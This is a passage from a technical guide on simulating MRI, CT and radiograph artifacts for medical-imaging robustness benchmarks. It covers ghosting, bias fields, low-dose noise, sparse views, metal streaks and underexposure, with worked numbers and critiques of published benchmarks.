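The TorchIO figures ignore a later step, in which the software restores part of the center of k-space after weakening the lines. By default, it restores only the central plane. Another library for brain MRI, brainrise, leaves the first 5% of frequencies untouched. Protecting a wider region leaves less coarse brightness in the ghosts, so they start to look like outlines instead of solid heads. A report should therefore give the share of k-space protected, along with the number of ghosts and their strength.

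#### What weakening lines leaves out

Breathing mostly changes where tissue is, and weakening lines changes only how strong the signal is. If the whole head sat in its original pose for even lines and was shifted by d pixels for odd lines, the image would be:

½ × (original + shifted) + ½ × (original − shifted), with the second part moved by 128 pixels

In areas of even brightness, the original and shifted images cancel, so the ghost is mainly edges. Weakening the k-space lines also copies the brain's interior. In a real scan, only the tissue that moves produces ghosts, so the front of the abdomen may leave copies while the spine leaves none. For a similar reason, Mielcarz and colleagues call their method periodic k-space ghosting and not a full simulation of motion, since it doesn't model how the patient's pose changes over time.

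How visible the ghosts are also depends on the images. Mielcarz and colleagues used brain tumor scans from the BraTS-Africa collection. BraTS scans come with the skull and scalp removed, so the simulation had no bright scalp to copy. The same settings would produce more visible ghosts on an ordinary head scan.

### Bias fields

In most clinical scans, bias fields come mainly from receiver coils, which pick up more signal from nearby tissue, and from radio pulses that excite some regions more strongly than others. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute bias fields to an uneven main magnetic field, but this more often distorts shapes or makes the signal disappear, particularly near air-filled spaces.

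The simulation multiplies each pixel by a smooth factor. A common choice is the exponential of a low-order polynomial in the pixel's position:

new image(x, y) = image(x, y) × exp( c1·x + c2·y + c3·x² + c4·x·y + c5·y² + … )

Here x and y run from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other. If c1 is 0.5 and all the other coefficients are zero, the factor is exp(−0.5) = 0.61 at the left edge, 1 in the middle and exp(0.5) = 1.65 at the right edge. The same tissue, with a true brightness of 100, would appear as 61 at the left edge and 165 at the right.

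The exponential keeps the factor positive. Mielcarz and colleagues used a simpler formula, in which the factor falls from 1 at the center of the volume to about 1 − 0.75λ at the corners. At their strongest setting, λ = 1.4, the corner factor is −0.05, and their software sets the resulting negative values to black. This does little harm in a brain scan, where the corners are usually air, but an abdomen can reach much closer to the edge.

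TorchIO uses polynomials up to the third order and draws each coefficient at random, with a default maximum size of 0.5. This default can produce a strong field because a cubic polynomial in three dimensions has 20 terms. At a corner where all the coordinates equal 1, the sum of 20 random coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5 has a standard deviation of 1.29. If the software takes the exponential of that sum, a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the brightness by 3.6. The documentation describes the field as a linear combination of polynomials and doesn't mention an exponential. A tester can check this by applying the transform to an image of constant brightness, since the output will be proportional to the field.

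Simulating a bias field on an 8-bit image can erase detail in bright areas, because pixel values cannot exceed 255. With a factor of 1.65, every pixel that started above 155 becomes pure white, which loses detail that a real bias field would have kept. It is better to multiply the original values and then convert the clean and degraded images to 8 bits with the same brightness range. Stretching each image separately to fill the range would also avoid the white patches, but it would change the overall brightness of one image relative to the other.

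The clean image may already have a bias field. Multiplying a scan that contains the field exp(−0.5x) by exp(0.5x) cancels the existing field and improves the image. Testers can estimate the existing field with standard correction software, or apply each simulated field in both directions and look for images that improve.

### Undersampling, aliasing, banding and noise

Scanners save time by recording fewer lines, which is called undersampling. MedQ-Deg includes it along with ghosting and bias fields. The simplest simulation sets the skipped lines to zero. Zeroing every second line is the same as the ghosting example with a factor of 0 instead of 0.8, and it gives the original image at half intensity plus an equally strong copy shifted by half the field of view. Modern scanners have several receiver coils and use the differences between them to work out the missing lines. Zeroing the lines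 leaves out this reconstruction, so the fault is much harsher than a doctor would normally see.

Aliasing, the folded-over anatomy that RobustMed-Bench includes, has the same mathematical origin, because spacing the lines farther apart shrinks the field of view. A tester can simulate it from a finished image. If the head spans 220 rows but the simulated field of view covers only 192, the tester crops the image to the central 192 rows, then adds the pixel values of the 14 rows cut from the top to those of the bottom 14 remaining rows, and the values of the 14 cut from the bottom to those of the top 14. The folding should be along the phase-encoding direction, since scanners can usually prevent it in the other direction by filtering the signal.

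The benchmark of Xu and colleagues includes the kind of banding that radio interference causes. Radiologists also use "banding" for the dark bands that an uneven magnetic field causes in some fast scans, so a report should define the term. A common model of this interference adds a large false value, or spike, to one entry of k-space. The spike adds a single wave across the whole image, and the spike's position in k-space sets the spacing and angle of the stripes.

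The strength of the stripes depends on the size of the spike relative to the largest entry in k-space. In an ordinary image, that entry is the central one, which is the sum of all the pixels, so a spike 0.45 times as large adds a wave whose height is 0.45 times the image's average brightness. Mielcarz and colleagues added two spikes and varied their size from 0.45 to 1.05 times the maximum. By default, TorchIO adds one spike of 1 to 3 times the maximum. On a slice with an average brightness of 60 out of 255, TorchIO's default spike adds a wave with a height of 60 to 180 gray levels, which could hide most of the anatomy.

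Mielcarz and colleagues also simulated Gibbs ringing, which is ripples beside sharp edges that appear when the scanner doesn't record the outer part of k-space. They kept only the central 107 to 169 entries along one axis. This also removes fine detail, so the resulting drop in performance reflects both ringing and blur.

To simulate Rician noise, the tester draws two independent sets of Gaussian noise, n1 and n2, with the same standard deviation σ, one for the real part of the signal and one for the imaginary part:

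new image = √( (image + n1)² + n2² )

Rician noise differs from Gaussian noise mainly in dark areas. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with σ = 0.1, Rician noise raises the average brightness of a black background to about 0.125, or 32 gray levels out of 255. Adding Gaussian noise and setting negative values to zero raises it to only about 0.04, or 10 gray levels. In tissue with a brightness of 0.5, Rician noise raises the average by only about 0.01. TorchIO's RandomNoise transform adds Gaussian noise, so simulating Rician noise requires the formula above.

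If a test combines several artifacts, the simulation should apply the bias field before the noise, because uneven coil sensitivity scales the signal but not the noise the receiver adds afterward. In the opposite order, the bias field would also scale the noise, making it incorrectly stronger in bright regions.

### Using TorchIO for a fixed test

The table lists the defaults in version 1 of TorchIO.

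| Transform | Main settings | Default |
|---|---|---|
| RandomMotion | Rotation, translation, number of movements | Up to 10 degrees and 10 mm either way, 2 movements |
| RandomGhosting | Number of ghosts, intensity, axis | 4 to 10 ghosts, intensity 0.5 to 1, any of the three axes |
| RandomBiasField | Largest coefficient, order of the polynomial | 0.5, third order |
| RandomSpike | Number of spikes, size relative to the k-space maximum | 1 spike, size 1 to 3 |
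| RandomNoise | Average and standard deviation of Gaussian noise | Average 0, standard deviation 0 to 0.25 |

The software draws new random values each time it applies one of these transforms. That suits training, but in a test two models could receive different images. A rotation drawn between −10 and 10 degrees can also be close to zero, leaving the image almost unchanged. It is safer to fix the values, save one copy of each degraded image, and give that copy to every model. The TorchIO paper describes a record of the transforms and random values used to produce each output, which testers can publish with their results. Choosing how large the fixed values should be requires comparison with real scans.

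Units are another common source of error. TorchIO measures movement in millimeters, so it needs the pixel size. According to its *RandomMotion* documentation, TorchIO by default treats each pixel in a bare array of numbers as 1 mm wide. If a slice has 512 pixels across 240 mm, its pixels are actually 0.47 mm wide, and a movement set to 10 mm is only 4.7 mm. Noise settings depend on the brightness scale, since a standard deviation of 0.25 is severe on a scale from 0 to 1 but invisible on a scale from 0 to 255.

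Moving from TorchIO version 1 to version 2 can cause a worse mistake. In mid-2026, TorchIO still described version 2 as an experimental pre-release and version 1 as the stable one. According to the *Migrating from v1 to v2* guide, some transforms do nothing under their new names unless the user supplies settings. Ghosting is one of them, because its default intensity is now 0. A tester who only updates the names would get "ghosted" images identical to the clean ones and wrongly conclude that every model is perfectly robust to ghosting. The software prints a warning, but it is easy to miss in a long run. Checking that each degraded file differs from its clean version takes a few seconds and catches the problem.

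Artifact names can also be ambiguous. MedQ-Deg lists "object rotation" and "object movement" as kinds of motion interference. Combining several poses in k-space produces a motion artifact, while rotating the finished image only changes the patient's position. Benchmarks should state which method they used.

### The limits of magnitude images

Finished images leave out phase, which in a real scan varies smoothly across the body and affects how a ghost combines with the anatomy underneath. In the earlier example, brain tissue with a brightness of 90 received a copy with a brightness of 20. If the two have the same phase, they add up to 110. If they have opposite phases, the result is 70. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, the result is √(90² + 20²), or about 92, and the ghost almost disappears. A real ghost can therefore be bright in one place, dark in another and nearly invisible in between.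 The simulated ghost in the example is bright everywhere because the simulation has no phase information.

Testers can improve on this by giving the image a smoothly varying synthetic phase before taking the Fourier transform. The phase won't match the patient's own, but the ghost will at least vary across the image.

Finished images also combine the signals from all the receiver coils. The coils that cause much of the bias field usually stay in place when the patient moves, so in a real scan the head moves through a fixed pattern of brightness. A simulator that rotates the finished image rotates that pattern too. Motion also interferes with the method scanners use to fill in skipped lines, because that method relies on the patient staying in the same position relative to the coils. The resulting errors can look quite different from ordinary ghosts, and a simulation that treats the image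 as coming from a single coil can't reproduce them.

With a full volume, TorchIO can simulate the nodding that a single-slice file rules out. But many clinical scans record each slice separately, with its own two-dimensional k-space, and TorchIO chooses one of the three axes at random. If that axis runs from slice to slice, the result is an artifact that such a scan can't produce. The ghosting transform has a setting that excludes this axis. For motion, the tester may have to code the four steps directly.

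Even within one slice, the tester needs to know which of the two directions was the phase-encoding direction. The original hospital file usually records this, but the exported image doesn't. The direction can determine whether a ghost of the moving eyes crosses the brain or passes in front of it. When it is unknown, the tester can simulate the artifact in both directions and report the results separately.

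## Simulating low-dose noise, missing views and metal streaks in CT

A CT simulator follows the same steps as an MRI simulator. It estimates what the scanner would have measured for a clean slice, corrupts those measurements, and reconstructs a new slice from them. In CT the measurements are X-ray readings, so the simulator has to estimate how many photons reach each detector element.

### The projection model

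Suppose the X-ray tube sends N0 photons toward one detector element. The body absorbs or deflects most of them, and the expected number that arrive is:

N = N0 × exp(−p)

Here p is the total attenuation along the ray. At CT energies, water has an attenuation coefficient of about 0.2 per centimeter, so 20 cm of water gives p = 4. The reconstruction uses p, which the scanner computes as ln(N0/N).

Photons arrive at random, so if the expected number is N, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √N. Taking the logarithm turns this into an error of about 1/√N in p.

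| Photons sent (N0) | Attenuation (p) | Photons arriving | Noise in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 | 1,832 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 183 | 0.074 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 91 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 9 | 0.33 |

Cutting the dose to a tenth raises the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Thicker anatomy can raise it more. A ray that crosses both shoulders passes through the equivalent of roughly 35 cm of water, which corresponds to p = 7. At full dose, that ray is noisier than a ray with p = 4 at a tenth of the dose.

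The detector's electronics add an error that doesn't shrink with the photon count. Simulators usually draw it from a Gaussian distribution. If its standard deviation equals 10 photons, the noise at p = 4 rises only from 0.023 to 0.024 at full dose, but from 0.074 to 0.092 at a tenth of that dose. A simulation without electronic noise is therefore least accurate at very low doses.

### From a stored slice to a low-dose one

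Most testers have only a reconstructed slice and must work backward from it:

1. Read the Hounsfield units (HU). The header of a hospital file gives a slope and an intercept, and HU = slope × stored value + intercept.
2. Convert them to attenuation per centimeter: μ = μ_water × (1 + HU/1000).
3. Forward-project the slice. For each angle and detector element, add up μ along the ray and multiply by the pixel width, which gives p.
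4. Calculate N0 × exp(−p), draw a Poisson random number with that average, and add the electronic noise.
5. Take the logarithm to get the noisy p.
6. Reconstruct by filtered back-projection, which sharpens each view with a filter, spreads it back across the slice along the rays it came from, and adds up all the views.
7. Convert the result to HU and export it with the same brightness window as the clean slice.

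These steps blur a slice slightly, so the clean baseline needs them too, with the noise turned off.

*CT-DegradBench* (Taifour, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to test whether software can recognize CT faults and judge their severity. It starts from 2,378 slices from 10 patients. To make the noise worse, it multiplies the error in the sinogram by up to 4 instead of lowering the photon count again. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of dose, so four times the error resembles a sixteenth of the dose. A real scan at that dose would also have near-zero photon counts and a larger share of electronic noise, which this shortcut leaves out.

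Pixel width is easy to get wrong. The slices in *PoCGM* (2025), a paper on reconstruction from few views, are 400 mm and 512 pixels wide, so each pixel is 0.78 mm wide and 256 pixels of water give p = 4. If the software treats each pixel as 1 mm wide, p becomes 5.12, and 598 photons arrive instead of 1,832. The result still looks like a believable low-dose scan, so people are unlikely to notice the error.

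Rescaling causes a similar error. *Low-Dose CT Reconstruction Using Dataset-free Learning* (2024) rescales each slice to the range 0 to 1 before projecting it. In an artifact test, this would make the noise depend on the brightest pixel. In a slice with a dense tooth, the soft tissue would be scaled down, so the slice would come out less noisy than a neighboring slice without one at the same nominal dose.

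A dose percentage also means little without N0. *Quantitative analysis of image quality in low-dose CT imaging for Covid-19 patients* (2021) took 10,000 photons as full dose, so its 10% scans used 1,000. The 5% scans in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) used 6,750, nearly seven times as many. *The LoDoPaB-CT Dataset* (2019), by Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues, presents over 40,000 chest slices with simulated measurements. Those simulations used 4,096 photons, according to *Computed Tomography Reconstruction Using Deep Image Prior and Learned Reconstruction Methods* (2020). The number of views matters too, because each view adds photons. A report should give N0, the number of views and the electronic noise along with the percentage.

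### Why the noise forms streaks

Reconstructing a slice spreads the error in one reading across all the pixels along its ray, whereas added Gaussian noise gives each pixel an independent error. The filter also puts weaker errors of the opposite sign on either side of the ray.

In a round part of the body, rays from every direction have errors of similar size, which combine into a fine grain. The shoulders and pelvis are much wider than they are deep, so sideways rays cross more tissue and are noisier. With 100,000 photons per reading, a sideways ray with p = 7 has 4.5 times the noise of a front-to-back ray with p = 4. The larger sideways errors stretch the grain into horizontal streaks, which can cross the spine and hide a fracture. Pixel-by-pixel Gaussian noise cannot reproduce these streaks, or the increase in noise where the body is thicker, at any setting.

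Real scanners partly compensate for differences in body thickness. Automatic exposure control raises the tube current at the angles where the body is thickest, and a bowtie filter, a piece of metal or plastic that is thinner in the middle, weakens the beam toward the body's edges. A simulation with one fixed N0 leaves out both and will usually exaggerate the sideways streaks.

### Noise that is already in the scan

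The stored slice already contains noise, so adding the full noise of a half-dose scan makes it too noisy. At p = 4, the half-dose noise should be 0.033, but the total is 0.040, which matches a scan at a third of the dose. The error matters less at a nominal tenth of the dose, where the result matches an eleventh.

The remedy is to add only the missing part. Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics*, give a formula by Yu and colleagues for this. Without its electronic-noise term, it is:

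new p = p + x × √( (1 − a)/a × exp(p)/N0 )

Here a is the fraction of the dose to simulate, N0 is the photon count of the original scan, and x is a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a = 0.1 and p = 4, the added noise is 0.070. Combined with the 0.023 already present, the total is 0.074, the correct value for a tenth of the dose. Yu's full method also accounts for the bowtie filter and exposure control, but it needs calibration data from the scanner. *Low-Dose CT Denoising via Sinogram Inner-Structure Transformer* (2022) applied the formula to stored spine slices.

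This double counting can be checked from the finished images and their source slices. If a simulator adds only the missing noise, the errors relative to the source slice at a half, a quarter and a tenth of the dose should be in the ratio 1 : 1.73 : 3. If it adds the full noise for each dose, the ratio should be 1 : 1.41 : 2.24. *AgentCT* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that recognizes and repairs CT artifacts, uses these three doses. Its published scores imply average errors of about 48, 66 and 108 HU, a ratio of 1 : 1.36 : 2.22. This suggests that the simulator added the full noise, in which case the "half dose" is closer to a third, though averages over many slices can't confirm it.

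*Direct Low-Dose CT Image Reconstruction on GPU using Out-Of-Core* (2024) describes a Mayo Clinic collection of about 300 patient studies with the recorded projections. The collection includes simulated versions at 25% of the original dose for heads and abdomens and 10% for chests, so testers wouldn't have to simulate these doses themselves. They would still need questions about the scans.

A neural network can also learn to make standard-dose scans look low-dose. Liu, Corino and colleagues trained lung-nodule classifiers on standard-dose scans and tested them on real low-dose ones. The best classifier trained on unaltered scans had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.789. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When a network called CycleGAN made the training scans look low-dose first, the AUC was 0.861. CycleGAN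 had learned from unlabeled images of the same patients later used for validation and testing, which may have helped. It is also risky for a paired test because it doesn't guarantee that the conversion will preserve small nodules.

### Missing views

Filtered back-projection spreads every view across the slice as a set of stripes. These stripes cancel outside the object that caused them if there are enough views; otherwise they remain visible as thin lines that fan out from bone and other sharp edges. A common rule of thumb is about 1.6 views per pixel of slice width over half a turn, or roughly 800 views for a 512-pixel slice.

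The tester can simulate this sparse-view artifact by keeping every nth view of the sinogram and reconstructing the image from those. Chen and colleagues kept 120, 60 or 30 of 720 views. Taifour and colleagues used 180, 90, 60 and 45 views. Dropping views also reduces the total number of photons, so a scan with an eighth of the views has both stripes and more noise. To study the stripes alone, the tester can leave out the noise or raise N0 to compensate.

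Xu and colleagues, who included low-dose and sparse-view faults in RobustMed-Bench, call both extremely common in practice. That is fair for low-dose scans but not for sparse-view ones, because ordinary hospital scanners record many hundreds of views per rotation. A 60-view slice mainly represents experimental or low-cost machines.

A limited-angle scan has closely spaced views but covers only part of the rotation. The reconstruction shows an edge sharply only if some measured ray runs along it. If no ray ran vertically, the vertical parts of the skull blur or disappear while the horizontal parts stay sharp, and the head looks stretched. This is much more serious than evenly spaced gaps between views, because a whole range of directions is missing.

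Taifour and colleagues also made isolated streaks by adding a constant of 0.25 to 2 to selected parts of the sinogram. Adding 2 to a sinogram value is equivalent to the detector recording only 14% of the photons it should have. This method is a simple stand-in for faulty readings and shows the effect of streaks without noise or metal.

### Metal streaks

Metal causes several errors at once, including beam hardening. An X-ray tube emits photons of many energies, and metal stops more of the low-energy ones, so the remaining beam penetrates more easily. Suppose a metal attenuates half the photons at 3 per centimeter and the other half at 1 per centimeter. One centimeter gives a reading of p = 1.57. Two centimeters should give 3.13, but they give only 2.68. The reading for a ray through two hip implants is therefore too low compared with readings for rays through one, and the reconstruction shows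 a dark band between the implants.

Photon starvation is the extreme form of low-dose noise. If p is 10 behind an implant, only about 5 of 100,000 photons reach the detector. Some readings will be zero, which has no logarithm, so the software has to substitute a small number. Substituting 1 photon gives p = 11.5, while substituting 0.001 gives 18.4. Papers seldom discuss this choice, but it can determine how bright the worst streaks are.

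Scatter has the opposite effect because photons deflected elsewhere in the body reach the detector behind the implant. If 50 of them join the 5 that came straight through, the scanner calculates p = 7.5 instead of 10, and the dark bands get darker. *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* (2024) describes a simulator that adds scattered photons at each energy before it draws the random photon count.

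#### Putting an implant into the sinogram

A realistic simulation starts by separating the slice into water-like tissue and bone. The tester draws a mask for the implant, removes the tissue inside it, and projects water, bone and metal separately. This gives the length L of each material along every ray. The expected count is then a sum over the energies E in the beam:

N = Σ N0(E) × exp( −[ μ_water(E)·L_water + μ_bone(E)·L_bone + μ_metal(E)·L_metal ] )

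The simulation then adds Poisson noise, takes the logarithm, corrects for beam hardening, and reconstructs the image. Scanners correct for beam hardening as if the whole body were water, so the correction works for soft tissue but leaves errors around metal and dense bone.

Chen and colleagues followed this method with the spectrum of a 120-kilovolt tube and 100 different masks. They used titanium for the mild setting, iron for the moderate one and gold for the severe one. The average SSIM against the clean slice, where 1 means identical, was 0.98 for titanium, 0.92 for iron and 0.38 for gold. Their scans showed the abdomen, where gold is rare, although it is common in teeth. With the 20 million photons they used per reading, about 900 still get through when p is 10, so beam hardening probably causes most of the damage at the milder settings. They do not list scatter among their steps.

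The simplest way to simulate metal is to give every pixel inside the mask one high attenuation value, then project and reconstruct the image. Taifour and colleagues did this and report artifacts similar to those around real implants. But with a single energy and no noise, the projections are all consistent with the same object, so the reconstruction is mostly clean. Any streaks come from the limited number of views and detector elements.

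Taifour and colleagues measured how far each simulated fault shifted the output of the image encoder in BioMedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. The size of the shift tracked severity closely for missing views (rank correlation 0.91) but hardly at all for metal (0.11). Standard image-quality measures also responded weakly to metal, which Taifour and colleagues attribute to the fault being local. Real metal streaks can cross the whole slice, so the simplified simulation may partly explain the weak response.

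Testers who don't want to build a simulator can use a public benchmark from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. *MGMAR* (2026) describes it as having 14,000 simulated cases, with paired sinograms and slices with and without metal artifacts. The metals include titanium, stainless steel and dental amalgam. The simulated implants have random fractal shapes, so they don't look like hip replacements. The benchmark also has 29 real scans with metal, but no artifact-free versions of them.

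Metal complicates the paired design from the earlier sections, because the degraded slice contains an implant as well as streaks. A model might change its answer because of the implant rather than the streaks. A better clean baseline is the original slice with the same implant pasted in but no streaks. The tester should also make sure the implant doesn't cover the finding the question asks about.

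#### Streaks painted on the picture

Drawing bright and dark lines outward from a point is much easier than simulating metal streaks from projections. Cui and colleagues include metal streaks and beam-hardening shadows among their CT perturbations and adjust the strength of these artifacts until the slice reaches a target SSIM, but they don't describe a projection model.

Streaks painted onto a CT image can look convincing and still be wrong in ways that affect the model's answer. In a real scan, the darkest bands lie along the lines that join dense objects, so their position depends on the implants and bones. A painted star has the same pattern wherever it is placed, and it may radiate from a spot with no metal, which a radiologist would find odd. Tests with painted streaks measure how distracting lines affect a model, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on scans of patients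 with hip implants.

### Clipped 8-bit slices

Clipping in 8-bit images makes the simulated photon count too low through lung and too high through bone. With a soft-tissue window from −160 to 240 HU, lung at −800 HU is stored as −160 HU. A ray through 20 cm of lung should have a line integral of p = 0.8, but the clipped values give 3.36, so the photon count is about 13 times too low. Five centimeters of bone at 1000 HU should add 2.0 to p, but the clipped values add only 1.24. The simulated scan therefore has too much noise in the chest and too little behind bone, where the streaks should be strongest.

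The air around the patient also ends up at −160, as if the body were surrounded by something nearly as dense as water. The tester can correct this by outlining the body and setting everything outside it to −1000, but lung and bone have no comparable fix. The LoDoPaB slices have a little random noise added to fill the gaps between whole-number pixel values, as *Low-Dose CT Reconstruction Using Dataset-free Learning* notes, but this noise can't restore clipped values.

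A wider window reduces clipping. *Leveraging Image Editing Foundation Models for Data-Efficient CT Metal Artifact Reduction* (2026) saves its 8-bit slices with a range of −500 to 1300 HU, which keeps most bone but still clips lung.

### Torch Radon and similar software

Forward projection and filtered back-projection are the slow steps, and several free libraries perform them. *TorchRadon* (Ronchetti, 2020) describes one that runs on graphics cards and extends PyTorch, a common neural network framework. It handles parallel rays and the fan-shaped beam of real scanners, and it can process many slices at once. Its functions are differentiable, so a neural network can train through them, but an artifact test doesn't need this.

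A basic simulation takes a few lines of code. The user lists the angles, creates a projector for a 512-pixel slice, and calls separate functions to compute the sinogram, filter it and back-project it. To simulate missing views, the user only needs to shorten the list of angles. torch-radon's *Source code for torch_radon* also includes functions that imitate noisy sensor readings and one that fixes the random seed, so that every model gets the same noise. For metal with a full spectrum, the user can project the three materials separately and write the code that sums over energies.

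Ronchetti compared the library with the older Astra Toolbox. The two libraries' projections of a standard test image differed by less than 0.1%. On a server graphics card, Torch Radon was more than 40 times faster, and more than 125 times faster with numbers stored in 16 bits instead of 32. The loss of precision in the sinogram was about 0.02%, far below the noise in any low-dose scan. However, the photon calculation should stay in 32 bits, because the usual 16-bit format can't hold numbers above 65,504 and a count of 100,000 photons would overflow.

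Speed matters less for a benchmark that degrades a few thousand slices once and saves them. Astra would be adequate, as would *CTorch* (2025), a newer PyTorch toolbox that also supports three-dimensional scans.

### What low dose looks like on a modern scanner

Plain filtered back-projection leaves strong grain in low-dose scans, but doctors now see this grain less often. Many current scanners use iterative reconstruction, which repeatedly adjusts the slice until it matches the detector readings, giving less weight to noisy readings and penalizing roughness. Others use neural networks trained to remove noise. The resulting slices are smoother, sometimes with a blotchy or waxy texture, and the main danger is now that faint lesions are smoothed away, rather than visible grain.

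Denoising can make a large difference. At a tenth of the dose, Chen and colleagues' slices had an SSIM of 0.44 after plain reconstruction and 0.98 after their denoising network. This is a favorable case, because the network had trained on the same kind of simulated noise. Still, a vision-language model that fails on the noisy slices might do well on the denoised ones a hospital would give it, or might miss a lesion that the network erased.

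A tester can cover more of this range by reconstructing the same noisy sinogram in more than one way. *Assessing radiomics feature stability with simulated CT acquisitions* (2022) used both filtered back-projection and an iterative method, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. Torch Radon includes iterative solvers, but they fit the slice to the readings, including the noise, so they don't imitate a manufacturer's product.

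### An early test on head CT

*Assessing Robustness to Noise* (Hooper, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) used realistic CT simulation to test a medical classifier several years before the vision-language benchmarks. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained at a well-funded hospital would work with cheaper scanners. They collected 9,776 head CTs, 55% of them abnormal, and trained a network to classify them as normal or abnormal.

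They then projected every scan again with CatSim, a GE simulator that models the X-ray spectrum, the bowtie filter and beam hardening. Each simulated scan had 984 views. From these scans they made versions with the tube current, the number of views or the angular coverage reduced by a factor of 4, 8 or 16.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original scans | AUC 0.77 |
| 16 times less tube current | AUC 0.65% lower |
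| 8 times fewer views | AUC 0.22% lower |
| A quarter of the angles | Sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.04 |
| A quarter of the angles, network retrained on such scans | AUC within 0.09% of the original |

The losses from low current and missing views are tiny. Even the 0.65% loss is about the size of the variation between networks trained with different random seeds (standard deviation 0.006). But the AUC of 0.77 on clean images is modest. Noise would barely lower the score of a network that mostly catches large, obvious abnormalities, and the overall score doesn't show whether the network began to miss small bleeds.

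Hooper and colleagues also left electronic noise out of their simulation. The original scans used 123 to 440 milliamperes, so the lowest simulated current was about 8 milliamperes, and electronic noise matters most at low currents. They argue that the low-current result is more believable because missing views, which electronic noise doesn't affect, also caused only a small loss. This is weak evidence because the stripes from missing views look different from electronic noise. They suggest checking real scans in future work.

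With a quarter of the angles, the network called nearly every scan abnormal. In a set where 55% of scans are abnormal, this would give about 56% accuracy, which could be mistaken for a moderate decline. The specificity of 0.04 shows that the network no longer distinguished normal scans from abnormal ones. A vision-language model that always answers "yes" when asked whether a degraded scan is abnormal would fail in the same way, so testers should report sensitivity and specificity for yes-or-no questions.

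## Simulating underexposed, rotated and blurred radiographs

Simulating a faulty radiograph takes fewer steps than simulating a faulty CT slice because there is no reconstruction to repeat. But X-ray machines process the image heavily before displaying it, which makes underexposure easy to simulate wrongly. A radiograph also contains no depth information, so a tester can't simulate a rotated patient from the image alone.

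### Underexposure on a digital detector

On photographic film, too little radiation left the picture too pale. In digital systems, however, processing after the exposure often determines brightness and contrast entirely, as Shepard, Wang and colleagues explain in *An exposure indicator for digital radiography*. The software finds the anatomy and scales its readings to fit a standard range of grays. If half the usual radiation arrives, the readings are about half as large, and the software scales them back up.

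Correcting the brightness of an underexposed radiograph can't restore the missing photons. By the same square-root rule as in CT, a pixel that receives 500 photons instead of 1,000 has 4.5% noise instead of 3.2%. The corrected image therefore has normal brightness but more grain.

A simulation that only darkens the image tests a real fault other than underexposure, such as a wrong display setting or processing that misjudged the anatomy because of a large metal implant. Unless the change pushes some pixels to pure black or white, it removes little information, and a model could largely undo it by rescaling the pixel values.

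### The exposure index and the deviation index

Because brightness no longer reveals the exposure, X-ray machines report it as a number. *Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters, anatomy* gives the definition from a 2008 international standard. The exposure index (EI) is 100 times the air kerma at the detector, in micrograys, for a standard beam called RQA-5. Air kerma measures how much energy the X-rays transfer to air, so an EI of 250 means 2.5 micrograys. The deviation index (DI) compares this with the target for the examination:

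DI = 10 × log10( EI / target EI )

Half the target exposure gives a DI of −3.0. Where photon noise dominates, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of √2, or 1.41.

| Share of target exposure | DI | Noise relative to the signal, compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0 | 1.00 times |
| 79% | −1.0 | 1.12 times |
| 50% | −3.0 | 1.41 times |
| 25% | −6.0 | 2.00 times |
| 10% | −10.0 | 3.16 times |

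*Bridging TG‐116 and TG‐232* points out that a DI is only as meaningful as its target, which each hospital or manufacturer sets for itself. A radiograph at −3.0 in a hospital with a high exposure target may be less noisy than one at 0.0 elsewhere. The EI also depends on the beam. According to *From the use of exposure index in quality control testing*, it is too high for beams more penetrating than RQA-5 and too low for less penetrating ones. Comparisons are therefore safest within one type of examination on one kind of machine.

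Hospital files can store these numbers. DICOM's *10.19 Exposure Index Macro* assigns tag 0018,1411 to the EI, 0018,1412 to the target and 0018,1413 to the DI. *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the DI to help grade chest films from MIMIC-CXR but cites its tag as 0018,1411, which may be a misprint. A tester who copied that tag would read EI values in the hundreds instead of DI values near zero.

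### Adding the missing noise

The best starting point is the detector's readings before processing. From there, the simulation has six steps:

1. Convert the readings so that they are proportional to the number of photons. If the file stores logarithms, undo them.
2. Estimate the number of photons N in each pixel. The RQA-5 beam carries about 30,000 photons per square millimeter for each microgray, so an EI of 250 and pixels 0.14 mm wide give an average of about 1,500.
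3. Choose the fraction a of the original exposure to simulate, and multiply every reading by a.
4. Add random noise with a variance of a × (1 − a) × N.
5. If the detector's electronic noise is known and has standard deviation σ, add more noise with standard deviation σ × √(1 − a²).
6. Put the clean and degraded versions through the same processing, including the brightness correction, and export them in the same way.

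As in low-dose CT, step 4 adds only the missing noise. With N = 1,000 and a = 0.5, step 3 leaves a noise of 16 photons, while a real exposure would have 22. The formula adds another 16. Independent errors combine as √(16² + 16²), so the total is about 22.

The added noise should also be slightly coarser than independent random values at each pixel. In most detectors, a layer of phosphor turns the X-rays into light, which spreads a little before the sensor records it, so neighboring pixels share some of their noise. The tester can imitate this by smoothing the added noise with the detector's blur and then scaling it back to its original variance.

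#### What a processed copy loses

A tester working from a processed 8-bit image no longer knows how gray levels relate to photon counts. This matters because the noise should differ across the chest. Suppose that at normal exposure a pixel behind the lung receives 2,000 photons and one behind the heart receives 200. At half exposure, their noise is 3.2% and 10%. If the 256 gray levels cover a hundredfold range of exposures on a logarithmic scale, the noise is 1.8 gray levels over the lung and 5.5 over the heart.

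Adding the same Gaussian noise everywhere makes the lungs too grainy or leaves the heart too clean. Real underexposure is most likely to hide a pneumonia or the tip of a feeding tube in the area behind the heart. A tester could assume a logarithmic gray scale and add more noise to the brighter areas, but edge enhancement and local contrast adjustment would make this inaccurate, especially on the JPEG version of MIMIC-CXR, where contrast has been evened out. The processing software may also have removed detail from areas it pushed to black or white.

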